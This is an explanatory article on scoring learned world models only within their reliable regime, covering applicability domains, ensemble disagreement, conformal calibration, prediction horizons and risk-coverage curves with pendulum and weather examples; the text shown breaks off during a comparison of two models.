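# Judging a learned world model where its predictions are reliable

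## What does it mean to score a world model only where it predicts reliably?

A learned world model is a system that has learned from data to predict how some part of the world will develop, often given a possible action. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces AI laboratories' current interest in world models back to him. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Some roboticists reserve the term for models that predict the consequences of actions, as *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist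 Agents* (2026) also includes models that take no action as input. This wider definition suits questions of accuracy better, because a weather forecast is right or wrong whether or not anyone acts on it.

Every learned world model predicts well for some inputs and badly for others. An evaluator can average its errors over all inputs, or can first identify the inputs on which it predicts reliably and score it only on those. The second approach has no single inventor. Machine-learning researchers call one version selective prediction, chemists speak of an applicability domain, engineers of an operating envelope, and physicists of a domain of validity.

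### Three models, and what they claim

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one, the IFS. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that such a model is trained to advance the atmosphere from one analysis (a best estimate of its state at a given moment) to the next. To forecast days ahead, it repeatedly takes its own output as its next input. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS beats the IFS on most variables, with errors 5 to 15 percent lower in the medium range.

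A robot that pushes objects around a table can use a model that predicts, from the current camera image and a candidate push, the images that would follow. A planner compares the predicted outcomes of many pushes, and the robot carries out the best one. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) traces this line of work, known as visual foresight, back to 2016.

It is disputed whether a language model that answers factual questions counts as a world model. It learned from text, but if someone asks it at what temperature water boils on a 3,000-metre mountain, they can check its answer with a thermometer. According to Quanta Magazine, several prominent researchers believe such systems must contain a small-scale model of reality, but the evidence so far points to large collections of disconnected rules of thumb.

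For all three, a *prediction* is a statement that someone will be able to check by observation. A *claim* is anything the model states or implies about the world, including predictions and statements about hidden quantities and laws. For a robot without scales, "the box will slide four centimetres" is a prediction, while "the box weighs 300 grams" is a claim about a hidden quantity.

People often use one score to judge whether a world model's predictions come true, whether its claims about hidden states and laws are true, and whether it is useful for choosing actions. A model can easily do well on one of these and poorly on another.

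Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When they blocked 1 percent of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. As Quanta Magazine points out, a system with a consistent internal street map could have found a way around the closures. The model's earlier accuracy was therefore good evidence that it could give directions, but not that it had such a map.

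Models with nearly the same total prediction error can also differ greatly in how useful they are for planning. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the world's state, but only six affect the agent's decisions. The researchers made two versions of an otherwise perfect model, adding noise to its predictions of the six irrelevant numbers in one and mostly to the six that matter in the other. The total errors of the two versions agreed to within 1 percent, but a planner reached the goal in 97 percent of attempts with the first and 37 percent with the second. The setting is artificial, since the designers knew in advance which numbers mattered and built a planner that reads only those, but the result shows that total error alone is not enough to judge a model.

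In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents in a text game of household chores. They rewarded one agent for predicting what it would really observe next, and another for matching observations taken from unrelated moments of play. The second agent predicted worse than the untrained model (27 percent correct, against 46 percent), yet it completed about 35 percent of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 11 percent for the untrained model. The agent trained on correct observations did better than the second agent by less than three percentage points. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than better prediction, perhaps from the trained agents' habit of weighing more candidate actions. The experiment used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and larger ones may behave differently.

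The rule of scoring a model only on inputs where it predicts reliably primarily concerns its predictions. A model can score perfectly under this rule while the other two matters remain open.

### The pendulum

Suppose a network learns how a weight swings on a rigid one-metre rod from recordings of swings that start from rest at angles of up to 20 degrees. Given a starting angle, it predicts the weight's position over the next several seconds. Someone then uses it to predict swings that start at 20, 60 and 90 degrees.

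The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of situations in the data from which a model learned, here the swings of up to 20 degrees. An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike those in the training distribution, in a sense that the evaluator has to specify each time. The 60- and 90-degree starts are out of distribution because of their angle. They are also physically harder to predict because wide swings take longer. A full swing from 90 degrees lasts about 18 percent longer than a tiny one, while from 20 degrees the difference is under 1 percent. A little measurement noise can hide an effect that small, so the network may have been able to fit the data without learning it.

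The network's answer at 20 degrees should surely count for or against it, though 20 degrees is at the very edge of the data. It is less clear whether the 90-degree answer should count. The network returns a trajectory for 90 degrees in the same format as for 10, with nothing to mark the difference. If one treats every output as an assertion, this one is a false assertion about pendulums. But one can also hold that a function has to return something for any input, and that this output expresses no belief at all. On either reading, if a wrong answer at 90 degrees cannot count against the network, a lucky correct answer at 60 degrees cannot count in its favour.

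The *reliable regime* is the set of inputs and time spans on which a model's prediction error stays below a stated limit. An experiment in *LEON* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how far it can differ from the training distribution. They trained several kinds of network on a damped pendulum at low energies and tested them in four energy bands. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in angle over eight seconds. The starting angles are calculated from the energies for a pendulum that starts from rest.

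| Test band | Equivalent starting angle | LEON | Transformer | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training range | 18° to 103° | 0.3° | 2.0° | 14° |
| Just above it | 103° to 129° | 2.8° | 18° | 49° |
| Further above | 129° to 160° | 15° | 59° | 85° |
| Over the top | none (full rotations) | 87° | 96° | 99° |

With an error limit of 5 degrees, the LEON network, whose internal structure imitates the mathematics of mechanical systems, is reliable well outside its training range, while the plain network is unreliable even inside its own. Reliability also depends on the time span. On over-the-top swings, LEON's error is 18 degrees over the first second and 87 degrees over eight seconds.

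An input can also be unfamiliar in ways other than angle. When Lu and colleagues lengthened the rod from 1 to 1.3 metres but kept the starting positions and speeds within the familiar range, LEON's prediction was off by about 63 degrees at the eighth second. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly notes that a robot's model may handle objects that look new but fail when the friction is new.

### The case for restricting the score

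Suppose a tester wants one number for the LEON network's error. On test swings from the training range alone, the typical error is 0.3 degrees. If 1 percent of the test cases are over-the-top swings, pooling the squared errors in the table gives roughly 9 degrees, and at 10 percent it gives roughly 28. The network is the same in all three cases, and only the share of over-the-top swings differs.

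There is often no correct proportion of odd cases to use when scoring a model. *Where World Models Break* (2026) describes a method for finding inputs on which world models fail. It notes that an input can be valid, meaning that the environment's ordinary controls can produce it, without being common where people will use the model. A collection of such failures therefore gives no estimate of how often failures occur.

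Errors far outside the regime are also poor evidence of what a network has learned. Picking angles at random would give a typical error of about 104 degrees, and all three networks come close to that on over-the-top swings. The plain network's speed predictions show this more clearly. Lu and colleagues trained it five times, with fresh data and fresh starting weights each time, and in every band above the training range the average speed error was thousands of radians per second or more. The spread between runs was about 2.2 times the average, which with five runs is possible only if a single run supplied nearly all of the error. The size of the error therefore depended on chance differences between training runs, and an average over all inputs mixes such guesses with predictions that reflect what the network learned from the data.

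Scoring a model only where it predicts reliably can make the score more accurate as well as higher. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) compares methods of cross-validation (testing on measurements held back from training) for maps that a model fills in from measurements at scattered sites. Where the map extended into conditions unlike those at the sites, every method overestimated the map's accuracy, including those designed for this situation. Limiting the map to its area of applicability brought the estimate closer to the true accuracy.

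### The case against

The inputs outside a regime are rarely a random sample of all inputs. People need forecasts most for record-breaking weather, as *Beyond the record* (2026) observes, but an AI weather model has only a few decades of past states to learn from. An earlier global study compared three such models with ECMWF's physics-based forecast on local records of heat, cold and wind, and concluded that AI models have a structural weakness in extrapolating to unprecedented conditions. *Beyond the record* disputes that this holds for AI models generally. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that AI models that forecast a range of outcomes, rather than a single one, beat the physics-based ensemble on record heat, though it does not rule out limits on extrapolation. The newer results seem to correct the earlier conclusion,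 at least for heat. A score confined to ordinary weather could not have settled this disagreement, because it would have excluded the records in question.

The problem is worse when an agent uses the model to plan, because a planner's inputs are not selected the way the training data were. The planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that this search can favour actions about which the model is too optimistic. An excellent score on typical inputs is therefore little reassurance if the planner often chooses atypical ones.

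Scoring a model only where it predicts reliably can also be circular. If the regime is defined as the region where errors are small, then small errors inside it are no achievement, and a tester can always shrink the region until the score looks perfect. This objection rules out any regime that a tester draws after seeing the answers, but it is much weaker against one fixed in advance.

These objections don't justify combining errors from inside and outside the reliable region in one average. In the pendulum example, that average could be anywhere from 0.3 to 28 degrees depending on which cases the tester chose, and such a figure wouldn't help protect people from a heatwave. But the objections do show that a report that leaves out the outside cases altogether is not only incomplete but can mislead, since a reader may take the good score for a general one.

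### The three numbers

An evaluation of this kind therefore has to report where the reliable regime ends, how accurate the model is inside it, and what happens outside it. Similar demands have appeared in several fields. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, want a learned driving simulator to specify the conditions and time span for which it is valid, and to detect and refuse inputs beyond them. They concede that general and reliable methods for doing so do not yet exist. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* asks anyone who deploys such a system where its representation stops being reliable and what happens when it reaches that point.

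A description of where the regime ends consists of the variables that define the boundary, the error limit, the horizon (how far ahead the model predicts) and the coverage (the share of test cases that fall inside). For LEON's pendulum, with a one-metre rod, an eight-second horizon and an error limit of 5 degrees, the boundary lies near a starting angle of 129 degrees. In the band just below that angle, nine swings in ten stay within the limit. The typical error inside the boundary ranges from 0.3 to about 3 degrees. Outside, it rises to 15 degrees and then to 87, and nothing in the network's output indicates the change.

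For the network trained only on swings of up to 20 degrees, we don't yet know the boundary beyond which predictions become unreliable. If tests on other swings place it at 30 degrees, the 20-degree prediction counts towards accuracy inside the boundary, and the predictions at 60 and 90 degrees are recorded as results outside it, whether right or wrong. If the tests place it at 70 degrees, the 60-degree prediction also counts towards accuracy inside the boundary, even though the network never trained on a swing that large.

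## How can the reliable regime be identified before the claims are scored?

If a tester defines the reliable regime as the cases in which a model's error stayed below some limit, every model gets a perfect score inside its regime, including one that has learned nothing. For example, a program that predicts a pendulum's angle by picking a random number between −180 and 180 degrees is within 5 degrees of the right answer about 3 percent of the time. With an error limit of 5 degrees, those cases become its reliable regime, and it gets a perfect score at 3 percent coverage.

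The trick fails once the tester has to describe the regime by its inputs and then test on new cases. The random program will be right on only about 3 percent of new swings from the starting angles it happened to get right before. Using separate data sets to train the model, draw the boundary and score the predictions therefore avoids the circularity. The boundary rule may use anything available before the outcome, such as the input or the model's internal state, but the tester can't change the rule after seeing the scores.

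Separate data doesn't stop a developer from choosing a tiny regime. If a network is accurate only for swings under 2 degrees, the developer can honestly report an excellent score there. The developer therefore also has to publish the coverage, meaning the share of test cases inside the regime, and describe the test set, because coverage depends on it. The developer has to publish the rule that defines the regime too, so that others can tell whether a new case falls inside.

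It also helps to check that the rule lowers the error more than random selection does. *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models* (2023) defines a series of increasingly strict domains for a model that predicts properties of molecules. For each domain, the researchers removed the molecules outside it from the test set and measured the error on the rest. They then repeated the measurement after removing the same number of molecules at random. Random removal leaves the error unchanged on average, so a larger drop in error under the rule is evidence that the rule identifies molecules for which the model is more reliable.

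### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists have worked under a version of this remedy for two decades. Regulators sometimes accept a computer model's prediction of a substance's toxicity, or another property, from its chemical structure. In November 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed that such a model should come with a precisely defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of fit and predictive power, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism (OECD, *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*, 2004). According to the accompanying notes, the domain must be defined because these models simplify chemistry and can be reliable only for some structures, properties and mechanisms.

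The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) turns these principles into checklists for regulators. It says developers should measure a model's performance inside the domain they have defined, and notes that a narrower domain generally gives better performance. It also warns that the measured performance will probably be too high if information from the test chemicals leaks into the model's development.

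Even a valid model can produce an unacceptable prediction, so the assessor also checks whether each substance is within the model's domain. If the substance is clearly outside, the assessor normally disregards the prediction, but may make an exception when, for example, nobody can carry out the experiment and the regulator still needs a number. If the substance is near the boundary, the assessor decides using other evidence, such as how well the model did on similar substances.

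World models are harder to handle in this way. A toxicity model makes one prediction about one substance, but a world model uses its own predictions as inputs, so it can start inside its domain and drift out of it a few steps later. Developers also have less information about where a learned model is valid. Wang and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a physics-based simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned one depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises.

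The OECD doesn't prescribe a single method for drawing the boundary. In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that no absolute ground truth exists for which inputs fall inside the boundary. Someone has to choose a definition, such as errors below a limit, and then find a rule that predicts which inputs meet it.

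### Boundaries drawn from the training inputs

The simplest rule is to count an input as inside the reliable regime if each variable falls between its lowest and highest values in the training data. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) illustrates an applicability domain with a linear model that is applicable between −1 and 1. Record-breaking weather is outside the training range by definition, at least in the variable that sets the record.

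With several variables, the range rule accepts combinations that never occurred in the training data. Suppose the pendulum network takes the weight's angle and speed as inputs and was trained only on swings of up to 20 degrees. In the largest of these swings, the weight is fastest at the bottom and momentarily still at 20 degrees. A weight moving at that top speed at 20 degrees is within both ranges, but this combination occurs only in a swing of about 28 degrees. The problem gets worse as variables are added. If the training data fill a ball, the ball takes up 79 percent of the enclosing box in two dimensions but only 0.25 percent in ten, so nearly all the combinations the rule accepts in ten dimensions are outside the training data.

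The *convex hull* excludes such corners. It is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces the hull's use as a validity domain for neural networks to Courrieu in 1994. A hull can still enclose large empty areas. Schultz and colleagues note that the hull of points on a circle includes the empty middle.

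In high dimensions the hull has the opposite fault and excludes almost every new point. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in *d* dimensions. A new point will probably fall inside the hull of the earlier ones only if there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d of them. The threshold is about 50 points for 20 dimensions, 670,000 for 50, and 11 trillion for 100, and a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions.

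Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, but Balestriero and colleagues found that they too mostly fall outside the hull as the number of dimensions grows. They tested the internal representations of a trained image-recognition network, using about a million ImageNet training images. When they kept 10 randomly chosen dimensions out of 512, 90 percent of the test images fell inside the hull. With 20 dimensions 26 percent did, and with 30 only 1 percent. They also found that having data on a simple curve doesn't help if the curve bends through many dimensions.

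These networks classify new images well even though nearly all of them are outside the hull. Being outside is therefore weak evidence that a prediction will be wrong. One response, which *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* also discusses, is to widen the hull by a margin, but then someone has to choose its width.

Other rules measure how close a new input is to the training data. They may use the distance to the nearest training point or the average distance to the nearest ten, and distance can be defined in many ways. Schultz and colleagues prefer density, because a point close to one stray training case is less well supported than a point close to hundreds. Their method, kernel density estimation, rescales the variables to comparable units, places a small bump on every training point and adds up the bumps. The height of the sum at a new input is its density, and inputs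 with a density below a cutoff are outside the domain.

They tried this on four materials datasets and one synthetic dataset, with several types of model. Low-density inputs generally had larger errors, less accurate uncertainty estimates and unfamiliar chemistry. The cutoff worked for most of the combinations they examined. This is good evidence that the cutoff works on tabular data with a moderate number of columns, but density is much harder to estimate for raw images. Developers of world models can instead apply such rules to the model's compressed internal states. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) fits an ellipsoid around those states and makes it large enough to contain most of a separate set of calibration data.

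Closeness to the training data can guarantee accuracy if one knows how much the true outcome can change as the input changes. Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, shows that if outcomes can change by up to *L* for each unit of change in the input, and nothing else is known about them, no learner can guarantee an error below ε at a distance of more than ε/L from its data. Suppose a pendulum's final angle can change by up to 3 degrees for each degree of starting angle. With an error limit of 5 degrees, the guarantee ends 1.7 degrees beyond the widest training swing. The LEON network stayed within that limit until about 26 degrees beyond its training range, so a rule based on this guarantee would reject many good predictions.

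The deeper weakness of all these rules is that they don't depend on the model. The density of a 120-degree swing is the same for LEON, the transformer and the plain network, but only LEON typically stays within the 5-degree limit there. Moving the cutoff can correct for some of this, but not for the plain network, which is unreliable even on familiar swings. The rules also can't detect a change in a variable they leave out. The 1.3-metre rod ruined LEON's predictions even though the starting angles and speeds were familiar.

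### Boundaries drawn from the model's behaviour

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task from different random starting weights, and sometimes on different samples of the data. The models tend to agree where the data constrain the answer and often diverge elsewhere, so a wide spread in their predictions can be a sign that the predictions are unreliable. Unlike density, this spread depends on what the models have learned.

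An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. Suppose five networks have trained on small, slightly noisy pendulum swings, and each has learned to predict the same period however wide the swing. At 60 degrees the true period is about 7 percent longer than for a tiny swing, so after 15 seconds the five predictions will agree with each other but place the weight on the wrong side. Adding more networks of the same kind won't help, because the error comes from the data and training method they share.

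The same amount of disagreement can also indicate different degrees of unfamiliarity in environments with different reward scales, as *UNIQ* (2026) notes for agents that learn from recorded data. A threshold that works for one task may therefore not work for another.

One can also train a second model to predict the first model's error. It should learn from errors on cases that the first model did not train on, because errors on the training cases are usually too small. With enough examples, it can learn that predictions are bad near the top of the swing or on slippery surfaces, without a hand-written rule. But the second model is also reliable only in some regime. If it has only seen errors from swings of up to 40 degrees, its estimate for 90 degrees is a guess. *Pixels to Proofs* uses a learned error predictor to estimate the directions in which the world model's errors tend to be larger.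 It does not assume that the predicted sizes are right, and sets the sizes with separate data instead.

### The knowledge boundary

*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) is the most explicit attempt to mark where a world model's predictions are reliable. It defines the model's knowledge boundary as the edge of that region and uses ensemble disagreement to approximate it. The method starts from DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and then practises inside it on imagined sequences of events, or *rollouts*. If the model's predictions are wrong, the agent practises on events that wouldn't happen in the actual environment.

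The method adds five small networks to the world model. Each receives the model's current internal state and an action, and predicts the encoding of the next observation. The variance of the five predictions is the uncertainty at that step.

This uncertainty normally rises as a rollout gets longer, so a single threshold would penalise every late step. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average and standard deviation for each step number. They flag a state if its uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above the average for its step, and discard a rollout if at least 25 percent of its states are flagged. This keeps rollouts that enter unfamiliar states only briefly. The agent also receives a bonus for uncertainty during practice, to encourage it to explore poorly understood situations and collect better data about them.

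In a simulated motorway task, the resulting agent earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3 and 413 for the best other method. It drove an average of 502 metres, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. Its crash intensity was worse, at 3,064 against 2,449, although driving farther also gave it more opportunity to crash. It achieved the best score on four of six robot-control tasks and four of five Atari games. The researchers had picked games on which DreamerV3 struggled, so these gains may not be typical. On the motorway task, the filter and the exploration bonus each outperformed DreamerV3 when used separately, and using both worked better still. Setting a separate threshold for each step also worked better than using a single pooled threshold.

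Those results show that the filter helps train agents. They are weaker evidence that it locates the reliable regime, because Liu and colleagues report rewards rather than prediction errors on each side of the boundary. The threshold is also relative to the current average, so if the model were equally bad everywhere, few states would stand out and most rollouts would pass. Scoring a model therefore requires a threshold tied to actual errors. The five networks also share the world model's internal state, so none of them has access to information missing from that state.

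### Split conformal calibration

*Conformal prediction* sets thresholds with a known miss rate. The split version uses a calibration set that was not used in training. Suppose a tester has 99 calibration swings and accepts a 10 percent miss rate. The tester runs the network on all 99, sorts the errors by size and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. If that error is 3.8 degrees, the tester can be 90 percent confident that the next prediction will be within 3.8 degrees of the truth.

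The reason is a counting argument. If the next swing and the 99 others are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than the 90th smallest of the others exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90 percent. With *n* calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the calibration error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023). The argument requires no assumption about how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

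The 90 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the coverage from any one set varies around the target according to a known distribution. (In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of outcomes that fall within the stated error, not the share of cases scored.) With 99 calibration cases, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points, so a tester might well get 87 or 93 percent. With 999 cases, it is about 1 point.

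World-model researchers also use the procedure to set thresholds for unfamiliarity. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) computes a model's uncertainty on held-out familiar transitions and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them are flagged. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) does much the same. The procedure guarantees a limit on false alarms for familiar cases, but not on how many unfamiliar cases go unflagged. For example, such a threshold would not flag the 60-degree case, where the five networks agree on the wrong period.

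### Why the guarantee is only an average

Suppose 90 percent of swings are narrow and 10 percent are wide. If the prediction error is within the threshold for every narrow swing and above it for every wide swing, coverage is exactly the promised 90 percent, but every prediction for a wide swing falls outside the stated error. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes a medical version of this problem, in which predictions could be inaccurate for whole subgroups of patients.

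No choice of threshold removes the difficulty entirely. A method that guaranteed 90 percent coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, would produce intervals of infinite average length whenever that distribution is continuous. A useful guarantee therefore requires either assumptions about the data or a more modest goal.

A modest goal is coverage within a few regions chosen in advance. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) describes how to calibrate for a region using only the calibration cases that fall inside it. For the wide swings, the tester would sort the errors of wide swings alone. With a 10 percent miss rate, the tester needs at least nine wide swings, and far more for a stable result. If only one swing in ten is wide, collecting 99 wide swings, for example, takes about 990 swings in all.

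*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) tries to reduce the data needed to calibrate a robot's motion model by using data from visually similar environments, which it identifies from camera images. It can then give wider error regions where the motion model is worse. So far the evidence comes from a simple simulated system, and environments that look alike may still behave differently, as the example of unfamiliar friction shows.

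A tester can also look for regions where coverage fails. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to predict, from the input alone, whether the outcome will fall within the stated error. If coverage were 90 percent everywhere, no classifier could do better than predicting a 90 percent chance every time. In the pendulum example, a classifier that used the width of the swing would predict every miss. In one illustration with a standard conformal method, the paper estimates that coverage differed from its target by at least 7.6 percentage points on average. The test can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because a better classifier might still find a pattern.

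Even the average guarantee depends on the calibration and test cases being exchangeable. Errors on narrow swings can't reliably predict errors on a later set of wide ones, and summer forecasts are poor calibration data for winter. A planner that seeks out unusual actions also breaks the assumption, and so can the choice of boundary. If a tester calibrates ten candidate boundaries and keeps the widest one that passes, the choice partly reflects luck, so the final score has to come from data that played no part in it.

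### How far ahead the regime extends

How far ahead the predictions are reliable depends on how quickly errors grow. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow roughly exponentially until they are as large as the system's ordinary variation. If an error grows as e^(0.5t), with *t* in days, it grows tenfold in 4.6 days. A forecast that starts with an error of 0.1 degrees then reaches a limit of 1 degree in that time. Reducing the initial error to 0.01 degrees adds only another 4.6 days.

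The growth rate, 0.5 per day in this example, is the system's largest *Lyapunov exponent*, λ. The horizon is ln(error limit / initial error) / λ. In systems where small differences neither grow nor shrink, the errors from each step add up, while the total error levels off if differences shrink.

In *Certified World Models*, Wang proposes estimating the horizon from the learned model itself. The model's *Jacobian* at each state is a matrix that describes how a tiny change in that state would change the predicted next state. Combining these matrices along a rollout gives the average rate at which small errors grow in the model, which is an estimate of λ. Because the estimate is uncertain, it gives a range of horizons. If the horizon is the time an error takes to grow tenfold, a rate of 0.5 ± 0.1 per day gives a horizon between 3.8 and 5.8 days. If the lower end of the interval for λ isn't above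 zero, the method gives no horizon, because the data don't establish that errors grow exponentially.

A stricter version looks for a bound on error growth instead of an average. It searches for a distance measure under which no step in the model's operating region stretches an error by more than a fixed factor. This guarantees a minimum horizon for small errors passing through the model, which is close to the real limit for systems that stretch errors uniformly. A diagnostic called the cone margin checks whether the directions in which errors grow stay clearly separate from those in which they shrink. When the margin is negative, this version abstains too, as it did for the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example of chaos.

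Neither version checks the model against the system it models. Wang reports that an ordinary network, trained on a simplified atmosphere with 40 variables, gave an estimate of λ about 3.4 times too large. Repeated estimates agreed closely but were all wrong. A network whose structure matched the symmetry of the system recovered the right values. Wang then used each network's horizon to decide when a single forecaster should use a limited number of fresh observations. The forecast exceeded its error limit in 10 percent of steps (the median of 20 runs) with the accurate horizon, and in 63 percent with the inaccurate one, which used up the observations too early. Recalibrating the ordinary network's horizon on separate data eliminated this difference.

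For publicly available models without such built-in symmetry, Wang treats the calculated horizon as a candidate and compares it with how fast errors grow in held-out data. In tests of TD-MPC2, a family of world models for robot control, the two agreed to within about 6 percent where errors grew, and the method gave no result where errors shrank. The experiments are small, and Wang presents them as a proof of principle.

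The approach was of little use for a robot pushing a block around a table. Errors grew too slowly for an exponential rate to be informative, and the model's local growth rates explained only 2 percent of the variation in its actual rollout errors. For a system like this, the tester has to measure the horizon directly, by running the model from 99 held-out starting states and finding the last step at which the 90th smallest error is still below the limit. The 90 percent level applies to each step separately, so the chance that a whole trajectory stays within the limit can be considerably lower.

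## How are claims scored inside the regime?

After a tester has fixed the regime's boundary on separate data, two numbers summarise a model's performance inside it. Let *g*(*x*) equal 1 for an input *x* inside the regime and 0 for one outside. *Coverage* is the average of *g*(*x*) over all test cases. *Selective error* is the average of the loss times *g*(*x*) over the same cases, divided by the coverage. The loss measures how wrong a prediction was. For example, it can be a squared error in degrees, or it can be 1 for a prediction that exceeds the error limit and 0 for one within it.

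Suppose 700 of 1,000 test cases fall inside the regime and the model gets 21 of those wrong. The average of loss times *g*(*x*) over all 1,000 cases is 2.1 percent, and dividing by the coverage of 0.7 gives a selective error of 3 percent. Without the division, the 300 unscored cases would count as correct predictions.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define both quantities for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. They note that any model can reach zero selective error by refusing every input. A less trivial method collects all the candidate rules that fit the training data and answers only where they agree. If one of the candidates is true and the data contain no mistakes, every answer will be right. With a finite list of candidates, the guaranteed limit on refusals shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the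 training set. With infinitely many, coverage may fall to zero. Even for classifiers that draw a straight boundary between two categories, some data force any method that guarantees zero error to refuse everything. A tester who wants useful coverage therefore usually has to accept some error.

### The risk-coverage curve

If a model's predictions come with confidence scores, the tester can try many boundaries. The tester sorts the test cases by confidence, accepts the most confident 1 percent, then the most confident 2 percent, and so on, and plots the selective error at each step. This plot is called the *risk-coverage curve*.

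In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) measured points on such a curve for a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The network was wrong on about 6.5 percent of all images. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 images to choose a confidence cutoff for each of several target error rates, then tested the cutoffs on about 5,000 others.

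| Target error | Coverage on new images | Error on accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% |

The curve depends on how accurate the predictions are and how well the confidence score ranks them. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores for the same kind of network. At 60 percent coverage, the error was 10 percent with one score and more than 20 percent with the other.

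Anyone using the model has to pick a point on the curve. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to do this. The user can set a maximum error and find the highest coverage that stays within it, or set a minimum coverage and find the lowest error.

### Problems with the area under the curve

Researchers who compare many methods often reduce the curve to the area under it, which is the average selective error over all levels of coverage. This average gives much more weight to the few most confident predictions. The most confident one is in every accepted group, and makes up all of the smallest group, half of the next and a third of the one after. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) writes the area as a weighted sum of errors. By that formula, in a test of 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident prediction has a weight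 of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of about 0.7, and one at the bottom 0.001.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that this can reverse a comparison. Of two methods they tested on the ten-category photographs, one was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but the other scored better on the area. The better method made 446 errors, and a few very confident ones caused most of its poor score. The images in those few cases were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so the area partly measured mistakes in the test set.

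Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of errors among accepted cases by the number of all cases, instead of the number of accepted ones, and then averaging over coverage levels. An error at the top of the confidence ranking then counts about twice as much as one in the middle, compared with eleven times as much under the usual area under the risk-coverage curve. When they ranked 13 confidence scores on six data sets, switching to the new measure changed the top three on five of the data sets.

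Any average over the whole curve has other weaknesses. A method that does very well at 50 to 70 percent coverage can have a better area than another method and still be worse at 80 percent, as *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out, and people may use it at 80 percent. The area also depends on how the tester computes it. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling the predictions of five separately calibrated models can give a noticeably different area from averaging the five models' areas.

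*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) uses a newer variant that gives each prediction two scores, one for likely mistakes and one for unfamiliar inputs. At each level of coverage, it keeps the pair of cutoffs with the lowest error, so adding a second score can never make the result worse, even if that score is useless. The measure gives an upper limit on performance in practice, where one must choose the cutoffs for new cases before seeing the answers.

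The area is still convenient for a first comparison of methods, but a user needs to know the error at a particular coverage. Some recent studies report both. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives the error at 80 and 90 percent coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) gives the coverage at several target errors and checks on held-out data that the model meets those error targets.

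### Two models with different coverage

Suppose a tester compares two models on the same 1,000 cases. Each has its own regime, fixed in advance.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases inside the regime | 700 | 950 |
| Errors inside | 21 (3%) | 57 (6%) |
| Errors outside | 120 of 300 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
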